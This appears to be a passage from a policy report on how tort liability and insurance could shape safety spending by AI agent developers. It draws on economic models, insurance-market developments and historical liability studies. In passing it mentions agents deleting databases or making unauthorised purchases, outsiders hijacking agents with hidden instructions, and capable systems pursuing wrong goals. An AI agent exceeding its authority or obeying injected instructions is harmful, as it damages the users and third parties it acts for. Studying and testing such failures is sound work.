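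The table shows how much developers of different sizes would spend on care, in millions of dollars.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, standard of 2.5 | Heightened duty, standard of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Under ordinary negligence, the developer worth $40 million does monitor. Testing alone would cost it $1 million plus a 5 percent chance of losing its $40 million, for an expected total of $3 million, while spending $2.5 million on care frees it from liability. Negligence produces efficient care once the developer has $30 million in assets, while strict liability does so only at $60 million. Shavell proved the general version of this result. But below some level of assets negligence fails too, because a company with almost nothing to lose has no reason to meet any standard. The common carrier's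 heightened duty requires the developer to have as many assets as strict liability does, because a more expensive standard tempts more companies to ignore it.

Insolvency has much the same effect as victims who never collect, and the thresholds are 30 and 60 percent in both cases. The two problems differ when a precaution makes accidents smaller instead of rarer. A developer that pays only half of its victims still saves 50 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents. But a developer worth $40 million saves nothing by cutting a $100 million accident to $50 million, because either one would bankrupt it.

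Shavell's ranking of the two rules assumes that spending on care does not reduce what a company could pay its victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* drops that assumption and finds that strict liability can then lead to more care than negligence. A company near bankruptcy pays for care partly with money that would otherwise have gone to its victims, so care costs it less. In the example the effect is tiny, lowering the threshold for strict liability from $60 million to $59.5 million and raising the one for negligence from $30 million to $31 million. It could matter for a start-up that would have to spend much of its capital on safety. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute that negligence is reliably better, and describe a case in which it can leave society worse off, better off or no different.

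Insolvency also makes strict liability less effective at limiting activity. In the five-market example, a strictly liable developer stayed out of the fourth market, where the agent was worth $4.5 million to customers. A developer worth $60 million would expect to pay only $1.5 million in damages there instead of $2.5 million, so its costs would be $4 million and it would enter.

### A $200 billion harm

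Ramakrishnan uses insolvency to argue for keeping AI developers under negligence. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety regimes. The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
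|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society, since it prevents $800 million more expected harm than the advanced one and costs $150 million more. But under strict liability the developer chooses the basic regime, because a catastrophe costs it $5 billion whether the victims lose $5 billion or $200 billion.

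Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant reason to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely it expects courts to reward lower risk. This is true of the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one. If courts require $50 million of safety spending, the developer will adopt the advanced regime, because the basic regime has an expected cost of $60 million. If courts require the comprehensive regime, as a correct comparison of costs and benefits would, compliance costs $200 million and the developer will choose the basic regime instead. Requiring the efficient level of care would therefore lead to less care than requiring only the advanced regime.

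Uncertainty about the verdict narrows the advantage further. A developer will choose the advanced regime over the basic one only if it expects that, with the advanced regime in place, it would lose fewer than 40 percent of the cases after a catastrophe. If a malfunction doctrine led juries to find against a careful developer 20 percent of the time, as supposed earlier, the advanced regime would cost $55 million and the developer would still adopt it. It would not adopt the comprehensive regime even if it were sure to win every case, because that regime costs more than the developer expects to lose without it.

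The gap between the rules closes as the developer's assets grow. The developer would adopt the comprehensive regime with at least $30 billion under a negligence standard that required it, and with at least $37.5 billion under strict liability. Market value is a poor guide to whether a real developer passes these thresholds, because much of it reflects investors' hopes for the company's future, and a catastrophe could destroy that value before any victim collected.

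In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt it. Negligence might, if a jury would find only the riskier release negligent. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can argue internally for better testing because good practice offers some protection from ruinous liability. Under strict liability they lack that argument, and people who think less about legal risk may have more influence over the decision.

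*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes using larger punitive damages to make developers pay for risks of this size before a catastrophe happens. If a smaller accident revealed the danger of a catastrophe, a court would add a sum to the award for that accident. Suppose the $5 billion developer also has a 50 percent chance of such a warning accident under the basic regime, 25 percent under the advanced one and 5 percent under the comprehensive one. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected costs would be about $560 million, $325 million and $255 million respectively, and it would choose the comprehensive regime.

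The scheme works because the developer can still pay when it is held liable. It depends on small accidents and catastrophes having the same causes, which a court might find hard to establish. It would also give developers a much stronger incentive to hide near misses.

### Compulsory cover, caps and pools

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the developer in Ramakrishnan's example adopted the basic regime and bought full cover at a fair price, it would pay a premium of $2 billion, 97.5 percent of it for harm that victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a company under a negligence rule buys no cover, because it can take due care and owe nothing. Real companies buy it partly because they cannot be sure that a court will find them careful.

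Governments can require liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected liability is $1,000, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $100. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, and the same cut in risk saves $500 if the insurer can see the improvement. The requirement therefore improves both people's decisions about whether to take part in the activity and the care they take in it.

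Full compulsory cover for the $200 billion harm would make the developer pay the whole social cost of its choices, so it would adopt the comprehensive regime. But no insurer would write a policy that large. The developer would still choose the comprehensive regime with $32.5 billion of cover on top of its own $5 billion, while $20 billion of cover would be enough for it to choose the advanced one. Weil and colleagues, who want compulsory insurance for some AI applications, warn that damages in the hundreds of billions may exceed what insurers can bear.

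Laws that require companies to be able to pay for the harm they cause can set low minimums, as in interstate trucking. Under rules based on the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, a company that hauls ordinary freight for hire in heavy trucks must be able to pay at least $750,000 for injuries and property damage, usually through insurance. Carriers of the most dangerous cargo must be able to pay at least $5 million. A serious crash can easily cost more than $750,000, and inflation reduces the real value of a minimum fixed in dollars.

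Federal rules require a trucker's insurance policy to include an endorsement that obliges the insurer to pay injured members of the public even when the policy excludes the accident. The insurer can then recover the money from the trucker. A similar requirement would be useful for AI agents, because without one a developer could satisfy a compulsory insurance law with a policy that excluded the harm its agents were most likely to cause.

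The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance for nuclear plants with an industry pool and a cap on liability. A plant's owners must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the owners' liability. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more. That total is less than half of the $37.5 billion that would have to be at stake before the developer in Ramakrishnan's example adopted the comprehensive regime.

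A liability cap affects care the same way a lack of assets does. A developer worth $100 billion whose liability stopped at $5 billion would face the same costs as the poorer one ($60 million, $75 million and $205 million) and would choose the basic regime. A cap mainly helps by giving insurers a figure they can commit to, so it makes sense only with compulsory insurance.

A pool pays victims more but does not automatically make the company at fault more careful. Suppose five developers, each with $5 billion, had to contribute everything they owned if any of them caused a catastrophe. The developer choosing its safety regime would still stand to lose $5 billion and would still prefer the basic one, but its choice would expose the other four to a loss of $20 billion. For the five together, the basic regime would cost $260 million, the advanced one $175 million and the comprehensive one $225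 million, so they would want the advanced regime and would need some power to insist on it. American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers compete more directly than power companies, and would probably accept inspection only by someone who could keep their methods from rivals.

Shavell's two papers consider other remedies, such as governments admitting only companies with enough assets of their own, but this would exclude some whose activity is worthwhile. For example, a chemical plant that could cause millions in losses may create only $100,000 of expected harm, which its owner could readily pay. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find a stronger case for exclusion when care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. Banning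 judgment-proof parties outright can then be the best policy. Care also affects the size of the harm in Ramakrishnan's choice between a $1 trillion and a $5 trillion disaster, although Kim and Koh modelled individuals, not companies.

Courts or legislatures could also make parent companies and other connected parties liable. This works if those parties have money at risk and some control over the developer. It would stop a rich company from putting a dangerous agent in a subsidiary with few assets. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes, an investor that merely sells the developer computing power would not be liable.

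Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes two arrangements that rely less on lawsuits. The first would give a developer immunity in return for audits and disclosure. It has the same limit as a negligence standard, since the $5 billion developer would pay for an audited regime that cost $50 million but not for one that cost $200 million. The second is a no-fault fund that would compensate victims quickly. If every developer paid the same levy, the fund would give them no added reason to take care. A levy that rose with each developer's risk would work much like an insurance premium, and whoever set it would face the same difficulties as an insurer.

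### Whether insurers can reward care

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. In the care model, a developer worth $40 million with no insurance tests its agent under strict liability. If the law required full cover and the premium did not depend on precautions, the developer would not even test, and the accident risk would double from 5 to 10 percent. If the insurer could see each precaution and charge for the remaining risk, the premium would be $5 million with testing alone and $2.5 million with monitoring as well. Any developer, however small, that could afford the premium would then choose efficient care.

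Whether insured developers invest in safety therefore depends largely on what the insurer can observe. Shavell notes that an insurer can cheaply check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but not how well the utility trains its plant operators. An insurer of AI agents could check for spending caps, activity logs and a human approval step. Whether staff read their alerts carefully is as hard for an insurer to judge as it is for a court, though an insurer can inspect before an accident and cancel the policy. Insurers also use deductibles and coverage limits to leave part of the loss with the policyholder, so carelessness still costs the policyholder money.

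Fear of moral hazard once led governments to ban liability insurance. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union did so and that Western countries prevented its sale for a time. A ban would make insured companies more careful and push some of them out of the activity, but it would leave more victims uncompensated and would not make a company with no assets more careful.

Insurers can also learn from claims. Under experience rating, a firm's premium depends on its own past claims, so carelessness costs it money later even if nobody saw it. This suits frequent, small losses, such as agents buying the wrong goods or deleting files, but insurers learn little from it about rare ones. In the model, a developer that takes efficient care has an 88 percent chance of going five years without an accident, and one that only tests has a 77 percent chance, so an insurer can hardly tell them apart by a clean record.

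For AI agents, even small claims may be a poor guide to future risk, because developers keep replacing the models that produced them. Weil and colleagues expect accidents caused by a lack of ability to become rarer as models improve, while accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal may become more serious. An insurer that lowered its premiums after several years with few claims could be rewarding progress on the first kind of accident while the danger from the second grew.

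Most of the available legal record on AI concerns other harms, so it doesn't help an insurer estimate how often a coding agent will wipe a database. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978 percent increase in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up 23 percent of the cases, and the personal injury category consisted of matters such as privacy violations.

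Insurers also do not know which liability rule courts will apply, so a premium that is fair under one rule could be far too low under another. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior, who advises the insurer Relm, told Douglas that this uncertainty is the biggest legal gap for agents. Lior favours strict liability while the technology is new and expects a move to negligence once developers have found the equivalent of seat belts and airbags.

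Losses from AI can also happen at the same time. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire run of faulty goods and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that each have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims costing $100 million in total. If all 1,000 use agents built on the same model and fail for the same reason, it faces a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case, and will charge higher premiums or refuse to sell coverage.

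These problems are least serious for modest losses that happen often and separately, because insurers can learn from the claims what good care involves, and worst for catastrophes that would leave a developer unable to pay the damages. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve the design of a shopping agent than to determine how a developer guards its most dangerous models.

### Insurance for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

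Most insurance for AI harm has come from policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call "silent AI" cover. According to a report Douglas cites, such policies account for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risks. A doctor's malpractice insurance, for instance, may pay for a mistake made with an AI system. Because the insurer has not priced the AI risk, the premium gives the doctor no reason to choose a safer system.

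Insurers have started to remove this cover, much as they removed hacking losses from standard policies about 20 years ago and then sold separate cyber insurance. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work.

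The forms define generative AI to include any system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This would cover almost any agent built on a language model, but might not cover a self-driving car that only steers and brakes. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would read the exclusions.

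Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. These approvals do not show how many policies now contain an exclusion, and Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought that some insurers would prefer to charge extra for the risk.

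General liability insurance does not usually pay for purely financial harm, so a loss like Heyneman's unauthorised sponsorship would more often fall under professional liability insurance. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion for professional liability policies and for policies that protect directors and fiduciaries. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, a customer's own AI procedures, and failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

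Lam defends exclusions, arguing that underwriters who cannot limit a new risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. The effect of exclusions on safety depends on who loses cover. A large company that must now pay for its agents' mistakes has more reason to supervise them or to demand better terms from the developer. If a small company cannot pay, the exclusion mostly reduces compensation for the people its agents harm.

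A company will not respond to a loss of cover that it has not noticed. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that insurers are narrowing cover through revised definitions, application questions and base forms, without a conspicuous AI exclusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which silent wording could lead to disputed claims. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, said that most companies had not bought AI policies and that many had lost AI cover, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). She also said that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim, but if she is right, the checklists that insurers use for cyber policies would reward the wrong precautions.

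New companies are selling the cover that standard policies leave out. In July 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced $15 million in funding and a plan to combine a safety standard, independent audits and insurance priced by how safe an agent proves to be. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to the discounts that drivers get for airbags and anti-lock brakes. He also cited earlier cases in which insurers had improved safety, including through electrical appliance testing and car crash tests. His forecast of a $500 billion market by 2030 looks optimistic given Kenneally's account of how few companies had bought AI policies by November 2026.

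According to *What is AIUC-1?* by the voice AI company ElevenLabs, AIUC's standard contains 51 requirements in six areas, from data privacy to accountability, and auditors also try to make the agent misbehave in thousands of simulations. ElevenLabs says it was the first to put into effect an insurance policy based on the standard, after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The tests draw on documented failures such as false answers, leaked data and attempts by outsiders to hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Insurance is best suited to everyday losses like these, and passing the tests reveals little about the chance of a catastrophe.

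An auditor's independence matters, and AIUC has close links to developers. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC, and another AIUC founder was chief operating officer of METR, which tests models for the leading developers. Ramakrishnan raised the same concern about independent testers in general. An insurer that pays claims has a financial reason to audit honestly, because it can lose money on the unsafe agents it approves. A certifier has less reason to do so if other insurers bear the losses, and AIUC works with insurance partners.

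Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to reduce moral hazard by monitoring every agent a customer runs, blocking harmful actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would have good reason to block mistakes well, because it would pay for the ones it missed. But an insurer can be judgment-proof too. Harbor raised $10 million, which would cover only 25 losses the size of the $400,000 database deletion, even if it had no other costs.

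There is little evidence so far that insurance premiums have changed how developers behave. The closest case is a customer of ElevenLabs that built a voice agent to handle property enquiries. ElevenLabs, which sells the underlying service, says that the customer earned certification in four weeks and that the process made the agent safer through testing and design changes. ElevenLabs did not say what its own insurance cost, or whether better test results had lowered the price. Certification also helps a company sell its agents to cautious businesses, so the customer might have made the same changes even if the insurance had been free.

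## What past changes in liability did to accidents and safety spending

There is still little direct evidence on how liability affects developers of AI agents, but legislatures have changed the liability of employers, drivers and manufacturers many times, and economists have measured what followed. Many of these changes also affected how careful the people at risk were, so a change in accidents does not by itself show how much a company spent on safety.

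### Injuries at work

Before 1911, an injured American worker usually had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had been careless, had accepted the risk, or had been injured because of another employee's mistake. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with workers' compensation, which pays for injuries arising from the job, whoever was at fault, but covers only part of the lost wages. Fishback and Kantor (2000) estimate in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that under the old system the family of a worker who died could expect about half a year's earnings. Under the new system, payments were worth roughly two to eight years' earnings in most states.

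Employers therefore had much more to lose from an accident, yet coal mining became deadlier. Fishback compared death rates in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for state safety rules, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and days the mines were open. The death rate was 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. It was 20 percent higher under laws that kept negligence but weakened employers' defences, or one more death for every 965 men working an average year. Buffum, another economist, found similar increases with a slightly different sample. Better reporting might explain some of the rise, although mine owners could not easily hide a death.

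Fishback and Kantor think the main cause was the way miners earned their pay. Mine owners paid them by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof earned less that day. Under negligence, a miner injured in a roof fall would probably get little or nothing, because the owner could blame his carelessness. Workers' compensation guaranteed him a payment, so he had less to lose by working faster and taking more risks. The owners could have prevented the extra roof falls only by hiring many more supervisors to check remote parts of the mine, and paying compensation was apparently cheaper. The care model predicts that any strictly liable company will also choose to pay compensation when a precaution is too expensive. The mine owners also had less reason to take precautions than a fully liable company, because compensation covered only part of a family's loss.

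Factory owners could prevent accidents more cheaply than coal mine owners could. A foreman could watch 60 men in a couple of hours, and guards over blades and gears prevented many injuries. The economist Chelius studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in 26 states from 1900 to 1940, and found that workers' compensation reduced them. This result is less certain than the one for coal, because Buffum reanalysed the same data with other methods and found a smaller drop that could have been due to chance.

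Research on later decades is more favourable to workers' compensation. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Viscusi and Moore (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work and estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. They concluded that higher insurance premiums gave employers a reason to improve safety, and that this outweighed any loss of care by workers. The figure is a projection, because every state already had workers' compensation by 1982.

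Experience rating may explain part of the difference between the two periods, but it cannot explain all of it. Fishback and Kantor describe premiums in the early twentieth century as only somewhat experience rated, so a dangerous employer may have paid little more than a safe one. But insurers and state funds already charged safer mines less, and mine owners responded with safety training and first-aid teams, yet deaths still rose. A premium discount encourages only precautions that cost the employer less than the discount saves.

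A company that runs an AI agent overnight is in some ways like the miner, because it gets more work done if nobody stops to check each step. If the developer paid for every loss, the company might check less, and the developer could not cheaply supervise the permissions that thousands of customers choose. But the developer can build a spending cap or a confirmation step into the agent once for all customers, much as a factory owner could fit a guard to a machine. Making developers pay for losses should therefore reduce accidents more when the remedy is a change to the agent than when it is closer attention from the user.

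### Drivers and their insurance

From 1970 on, most American states began requiring drivers to carry insurance. Sixteen also had no-fault laws by 1975. Under these laws, injured drivers claim on their own insurance regardless of who caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if their losses or injuries pass a threshold. A careless driver therefore faces less liability than under a negligence rule.

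Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the country. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. Because most no-fault states had introduced compulsory insurance at the same time, they compared those states with states that had compulsory insurance alone. When they looked only at the few years around each law's introduction, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Earlier studies had variously found that no-fault laws increased deaths, reduced them or made no difference.

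Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13 percent. Using drivers who bought insurance only because the law changed, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2 percent. Yet they found no clear change in death rates when they looked directly at states that made insurance compulsory. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the effect. That explanation is plausible but untested, so their 2 percent estimate is less reliable than the finding that the laws increased insurance coverage. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, links higher compulsory minimums to higher death rates.

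These results are a reason for caution about requiring AI developers to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance improves care only if premiums depend on the precautions taken, and car insurers could not see most of what drivers did. Drivers also had their own lives to protect. Developers have no comparable reason to be careful, so premiums that did not depend on precautions could weaken their care even more. But an insurer could inspect a developer's records far more closely than a car insurer can watch a driver.

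### Old aircraft

A change in liability can alter the care that both sides take to prevent accidents at work and on the road. A 1994 law on small aircraft let economists study one side, the owners and pilots, alone. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt, largely because people could sue them over planes they had built decades earlier. Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act, injured people generally cannot sue the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once it is more than 18 years old. The law immediately ended makers' liability for about 65 percent of such aircraft. Makers could do little to change planes they had already sold, so any sudden change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

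In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok analysed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they oversampled planes that had been in accidents, then weighted the data to match the whole fleet. After allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture, they found that the chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent once the maker's liability ended. The drop was similar for planes that turned 18 after 1994. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no effect. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the later, published estimate as 13.6 percent.

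Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, although the evidence for this comes from planes that had crashed, which may not be typical. The estimated fall in accidents is less certain when Helland and Tabarrok compare only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes. In that comparison it is about 15 percent and not statistically significant. The study measures the care taken by owners and pilots but not by manufacturers, which is its main limitation as evidence about developers' spending.

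Heavy liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in service. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the industry's liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. They estimate that the accident rate was 25 to 35 percent higher over 1981 to 2000 because the fleet was older as a result. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Their estimate depends on liability having caused the collapse in sales, but the recessions of the early 1980s probably contributed too.

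A developer of AI agents most resembles the maker of an old plane once the developer has published its model's weights, because it can no longer change the copies people have downloaded. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can improve it every week, so ending its liability would also remove a reason to fix faults. Users of AI agents have less at stake than pilots, especially when the harm would fall on a stranger.

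### The missing study of common carriers

None of these studies isolates the effect of the common carrier's heightened duty to passengers. The closest evidence concerns railway workers. Fishback and Kantor report Buffum's finding that railway accident rates fell after a 1906 federal law limited the defences that interstate railways could use against injured employees. This suggests that railways responded to liability, but the law did not change what they owed to passengers.

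New York abandoned the heightened duty in *Bethel* in 1998, which would allow a more direct test. A researcher could compare bus injuries there before and after the decision with bus injuries in New Jersey, which kept the duty. A small difference could still come from new buses, budgets or safety rules. The Washington Metro would be a poor test of precautions because the same trains run under both standards, but comparing claims from the District of Columbia and Maryland might show whether the stricter jury instruction changes verdicts. Airlines are harder to study because deaths are rare and the Montreal Convention changes its liability threshold for all members at once.

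### Research and new products

Liability can also affect safety by changing which products companies develop. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using spending on liability insurance as a measure of expected liability. They estimated that liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15 percent at the average level of liability costs, but lowered it at very high levels. Because the study compares companies over a short period, the positive result could have arisen because companies with many new and risky products spend more on research and also pay more for insurance. The study also doesn't show how much of the additional research spending went to safety.

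A study of medical implants shows how liability can block innovation by companies that are not the main target of lawsuits. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after patients had problems with its products, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Makers of silicone for breast implants also faced lawsuits. Suppliers of both materials then stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants, because the sales brought little revenue and unpredictable risk.

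*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents by American companies also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. DuPont and the other material suppliers did not reduce their research on polymers. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they had helped design or make the implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer the recovery as an illustration and do not estimate how much of it the exemption caused.

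The study measures inventions but not patients' safety. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they do not subtract the harm those devices might have done. They say the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, because the harms are hard to predict and many start-ups would go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

A developer that supplies a model to thousands of small businesses is in much the same position as DuPont. If the developer could end up paying for accidents at medical start-ups, it might refuse to serve them. The rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, under which the manufacturer pays whenever nobody else was negligent, could have this effect. But the 1998 exemption would be a poor precedent for AI agents, because DuPont did not design the jaw implants, whereas how a developer trains an agent determines much of what it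 does.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit over a type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. The company's competitors also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. The effect did not spread to other types of device, applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the companies kept filing patents at the same rate.

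Devices that appeared during and after the litigation were less likely to be involved in deaths or serious injuries, and the companies patented more safety features. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that liability can lead companies to make safer products. But companies are not sued at random, and a company with a dangerous device might have redesigned it anyway. Galasso and Luo tried to address this by using two outside causes of differences in litigation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had collected injury reports for some devices in a database it did not show to the public, and a 2008 Supreme Court ruling protected the most strictly tested devices from many lawsuits. They confirmed the slowdown in new products both ways, but they describe these as tests of that slowdown and not of the improvement in safety.

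Jurors may also penalise a product for being new. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a new product can be safer overall yet carry unfamiliar risks, and that a bias against such risks would discourage useful inventions. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. An AI agent that makes fewer but less familiar mistakes than a human clerk could face the same reaction.

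### Polinsky and Shavell's challenge

Liability could also be unnecessary where other pressures already make companies careful. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that this is true of many widely sold products. Customers avoid products they believe are dangerous, journalists report problems that affect thousands of people, and large companies have reputations to protect. Regulators also set standards for cars, drugs, aircraft and many household goods. Liability is therefore worth having only if it adds enough safety to justify its cost, and the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive.

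Polinsky and Shavell found no statistical evidence that product liability had improved the safety of the three widely sold products researchers had studied: small aircraft, cars and the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. They accept that liability has other benefits, because it raises prices to reflect risk and compensates victims, but they point out that consumers may already know the risks and that many victims have other insurance. They consider payments for pain and suffering a drawback, because customers in effect buy insurance for these losses through higher prices, and they would not normally choose to buy it.

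Polinsky and Shavell's argument covers all liability to customers, including ordinary negligence, so it doesn't help in choosing between negligence and strict product liability. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, point out that following it would leave a woman burned by her toaster with no claim, even if she could prove that the manufacturer had unreasonably ignored the risk of fire. They think people wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker accountable, whatever the effect on safety. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation.

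Goldberg and Zipursky also dispute the evidence, arguing that it is unfair to make defenders of liability prove a safety benefit when there are few studies and the data are poor. Two earlier reviews of the same research had reached no firm conclusion. John Graham, in a study Polinsky and Shavell rely on, judged that liability had contributed to most of the car safety improvements he examined. Executives interviewed for a 1983 study said that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although they often could not tell what it required of them.

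Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. Much of what makes a plane safe also keeps it in the air, so manufacturers would have to work on it even without lawsuits. Vaccine makers have few alternative designs to choose from. Helland and Tabarrok's study of the 1994 aviation law does not settle the question either, because it measured what pilots did after manufacturers stopped being liable for old planes.

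The reply's strongest point is that market, regulatory and legal pressure depend on one another, so markets and regulators might do less without the facts that lawsuits uncover. Galasso and Luo also found that public access to the FDA's injury reports made lawsuits more likely. Markets can be slow, too. Goldberg and Zipursky note that defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. But the reply does not answer the point about legal costs, and Goldberg and Zipursky concede that product liability is expensive and sometimes unpredictable.

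### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Polinsky and Shavell's argument fits AI agents best where customers notice the harm. A few large developers sell agents to many people, and journalists are eager to report the agents' failures. A newspaper column got OpenAI to respond to Operator's egg purchase. A lawsuit over $31 would have cost far more than the loss and probably added little.

Customers are much less able to judge rare or hidden failures. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure can fail even for a widely sold product if the harm is small, infrequent, hard to trace or slow to appear by many years. A company that loses its records may not know whether its own settings, the developer's model or another company's tool caused a failure. Users cannot easily compare how often two agents make such mistakes, the problem De Chiara and colleagues modelled. Agents that a small company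 builds for a narrow trade may also attract little attention from journalists or regulators, and Polinsky and Shavell think liability is more likely to be worthwhile for such products.

Regulation is a weaker substitute for liability with software agents than with drugs or aircraft. In 2010 the FDA's drug centre had about 3,000 employees, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aircraft accident. No American agency has a comparable duty to investigate when a shopping or coding agent causes harm. Warner's proposal to register certain agents with the Federal Trade Commission is still a draft. Self-driving cars are closer to the products Polinsky and Shavell had in mind, because federal regulators already set safety standards for cars and can order recalls.

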